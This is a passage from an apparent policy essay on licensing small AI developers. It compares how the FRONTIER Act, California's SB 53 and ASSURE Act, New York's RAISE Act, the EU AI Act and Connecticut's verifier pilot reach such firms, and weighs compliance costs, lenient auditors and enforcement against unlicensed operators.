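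The procedure for revoking a licence needs to be fast and fair. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, has a useful design for emergency orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and need a new finding to continue. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

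Even a short suspension is serious for a small firm. A 45-day suspension would cost the firm in the running example about $150,000 of its yearly gain, and clients might leave for good. Switching off its agents suddenly could also harm the clients who depend on them. For minor faults, the regulator could instead stop the firm from taking new clients until it fixed the problem.

### Whom the present rules reach

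No law or bill described here would license small developers in this way. Most target the companies that train the largest models.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The model must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of the duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue (Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. At the rental price given earlier for B200 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $300 million. Large customers pay much less, but no firm with $3 million will reach the compute threshold.

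The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion. It would have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. Below these tiers, a frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

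The bill counts the computing power used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A start-up that fine-tuned a model already above the threshold might therefore have a "frontier model". It probably wouldn't be a "frontier developer", because a frontier developer must itself have used that much computing power in training, but the wording is ambiguous.

Two other features make the bill a poor fit for small firms. It deals with disasters on the same scale as those SB 53 covers, and its damage threshold of $1 billion is ten times the harm in the running example. Officials could also raise the computing thresholds but never lower them. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so more of those models will fall below the thresholds.

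The bill would also override state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, but it would leave states free to regulate how companies deploy and use AI, so a state could still license agents that handle clients' money. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees in July. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

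Two Senate plans come closer to licensing. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The other plan, a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, Stan reports. Stan adds that companies could challenge a decision in federal court and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

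California's proposed ASSURE Act, introduced on December 7, 2026, would strengthen SB 53. Companies that train the most advanced models would have to assess them for catastrophic risk before using or releasing them, and report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The state would also assign evaluators to work inside any of these companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research.

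Under Connecticut's pilot, as Weil describes it, the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court without protecting them completely. Such a certificate offers little to a judgment-proof firm. Even complete immunity would save the firm in the running example only $60,000 a year in expected damages, so it would not spend $400,000 on care to get a certificate.

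Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a firm that significantly modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version, with duties that cover only its modification. As a guide, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuner would have to use more than five trillion. The job described earlier used 30 million. At the same price per token, reaching the threshold would cost about $5 million, more than the firm in the running example owns.

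The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply whatever the size of the firm or model. They will cover listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit. For most of these uses, the firm checks its own compliance. The list covers AI that helps judges but not AI that advises litigants, nor does it automatically include agents with access to clients' bank accounts.

The table shows which small developers each measure would cover.

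| Law or proposal | Builds on another company's model | Fine-tunes an open-weight model | Trains its own model | Runs agents for clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Only above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | Only above a third of the original compute | Yes, if it is general-purpose | No |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Listed uses only | Listed uses only | Listed uses only | Listed uses only |
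| FRONTIER Act | No | Probably not | Only above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Senate draft | No | Probably not | Only the most advanced models | No |
| ASSURE Act | No | Probably not | Only the most advanced models | No |
| Connecticut pilot | If it seeks a certificate | If it seeks a certificate | If it seeks a certificate | If it seeks a certificate |

The firm in the running example would escape every compulsory measure here unless it sold a product for one of the uses on the EU's list. Legislators intended to leave such firms out. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it focuses on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That narrow focus makes sense for disasters that only the most capable models can cause, but it leaves out harm that depends on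 how a small firm connects an ordinary model to its clients' systems.

### Compliance costs and competition

A licence has fixed costs that weigh more on small firms. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for the AI Act, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. If the higher set-up cost is spread over five years, set-up and maintenance together cost about $160,000 a year. That would use up more than half of the $0.3 million that the careful firm in the running example is worth to society, but would barely affect a company with 100 times the revenue.

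The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, shows that such costs can drive products off the market. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019, and found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have handled people's data carelessly, so losing them was not entirely harmful. But a cut that deep among AI services would almost certainly remove many useful ones, which is a strong reason to keep the trigger narrow.

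Rules can also help large companies gain market share. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers. Small suppliers lost the most, and their market became 17% more concentrated.

Some people suspect that large AI companies support regulation for this reason. OpenAI has backed two California laws on AI auditors and, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports, the FRONTIER Act. So far the suspicion isn't well supported, because most of the rules OpenAI has backed would burden it and spare its smallest rivals. The worry would be more serious if legislators extended the same duties to all developers. A licence for small firms should have a published list of requirements, a fixed deadline for decisions and no role for competitors in granting it.

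### Auditors and verifiers

Governments that lack inspectors can have private auditors check developers instead. California took a step towards this in September 2026 with two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The state has until January 2029 to open the register, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out audits required by state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade association objected that California was writing its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

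Firms may choose lenient auditors. Weil compares private verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis. In the running example, an auditor who overlooked the missing safeguards would save the firm $0.4 million a year. That is far more than an ordinary audit fee, so the firm could pay well above the usual fee for a favourable report and still save money.

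The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be unsafe. Weil objects that a government able to police verifiers that well would have much less need for them. Timing is also a problem. If a careless firm has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, a lenient verifier with ten such clients would work for five years on average before one of them caused a disaster.

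An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better way to run audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 factories, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

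Like those factories, small AI developers are numerous and have to meet a single standard. A regulator could charge every licensed firm the same audit fee, assign the auditors itself and recheck a sample of their work. The ASSURE Act applies the same principle to large companies by having the state assign their evaluators.

### Firms that never apply

Licensing has no effect on a firm that downloads a model and starts work without telling anyone. If the firm in the running example complied with a licence that required $27 million of insurance or assets, it would pay about $0.4 million for care, $0.12 million for insurance and $0.16 million for paperwork. Avoiding all three would save it $0.68 million a year. To deter firms from doing this with a $3 million fine, the regulator would have to catch about 23% of unlicensed firms each year, without a list of them to work from.

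Suppliers and customers can find many of these firms more easily than an inspector can. A hosting company could ask for a licence number before running an agent that could move money, and a bank could ask for one before giving the agent access to an account. These checks would miss a firm that ran a smaller model on its own machine and sold to customers who didn't ask for a licence.

Stricter licences make this problem worse, because every extra requirement increases what a firm saves by operating without a licence. If the paperwork in the example cost $0.5 million instead of $0.16 million, the regulator would have to catch 34% of unlicensed firms. A regulator with few investigators may therefore get more firms to take care if it requires four or five precautions that it can check, rather than everything a good firm would do.
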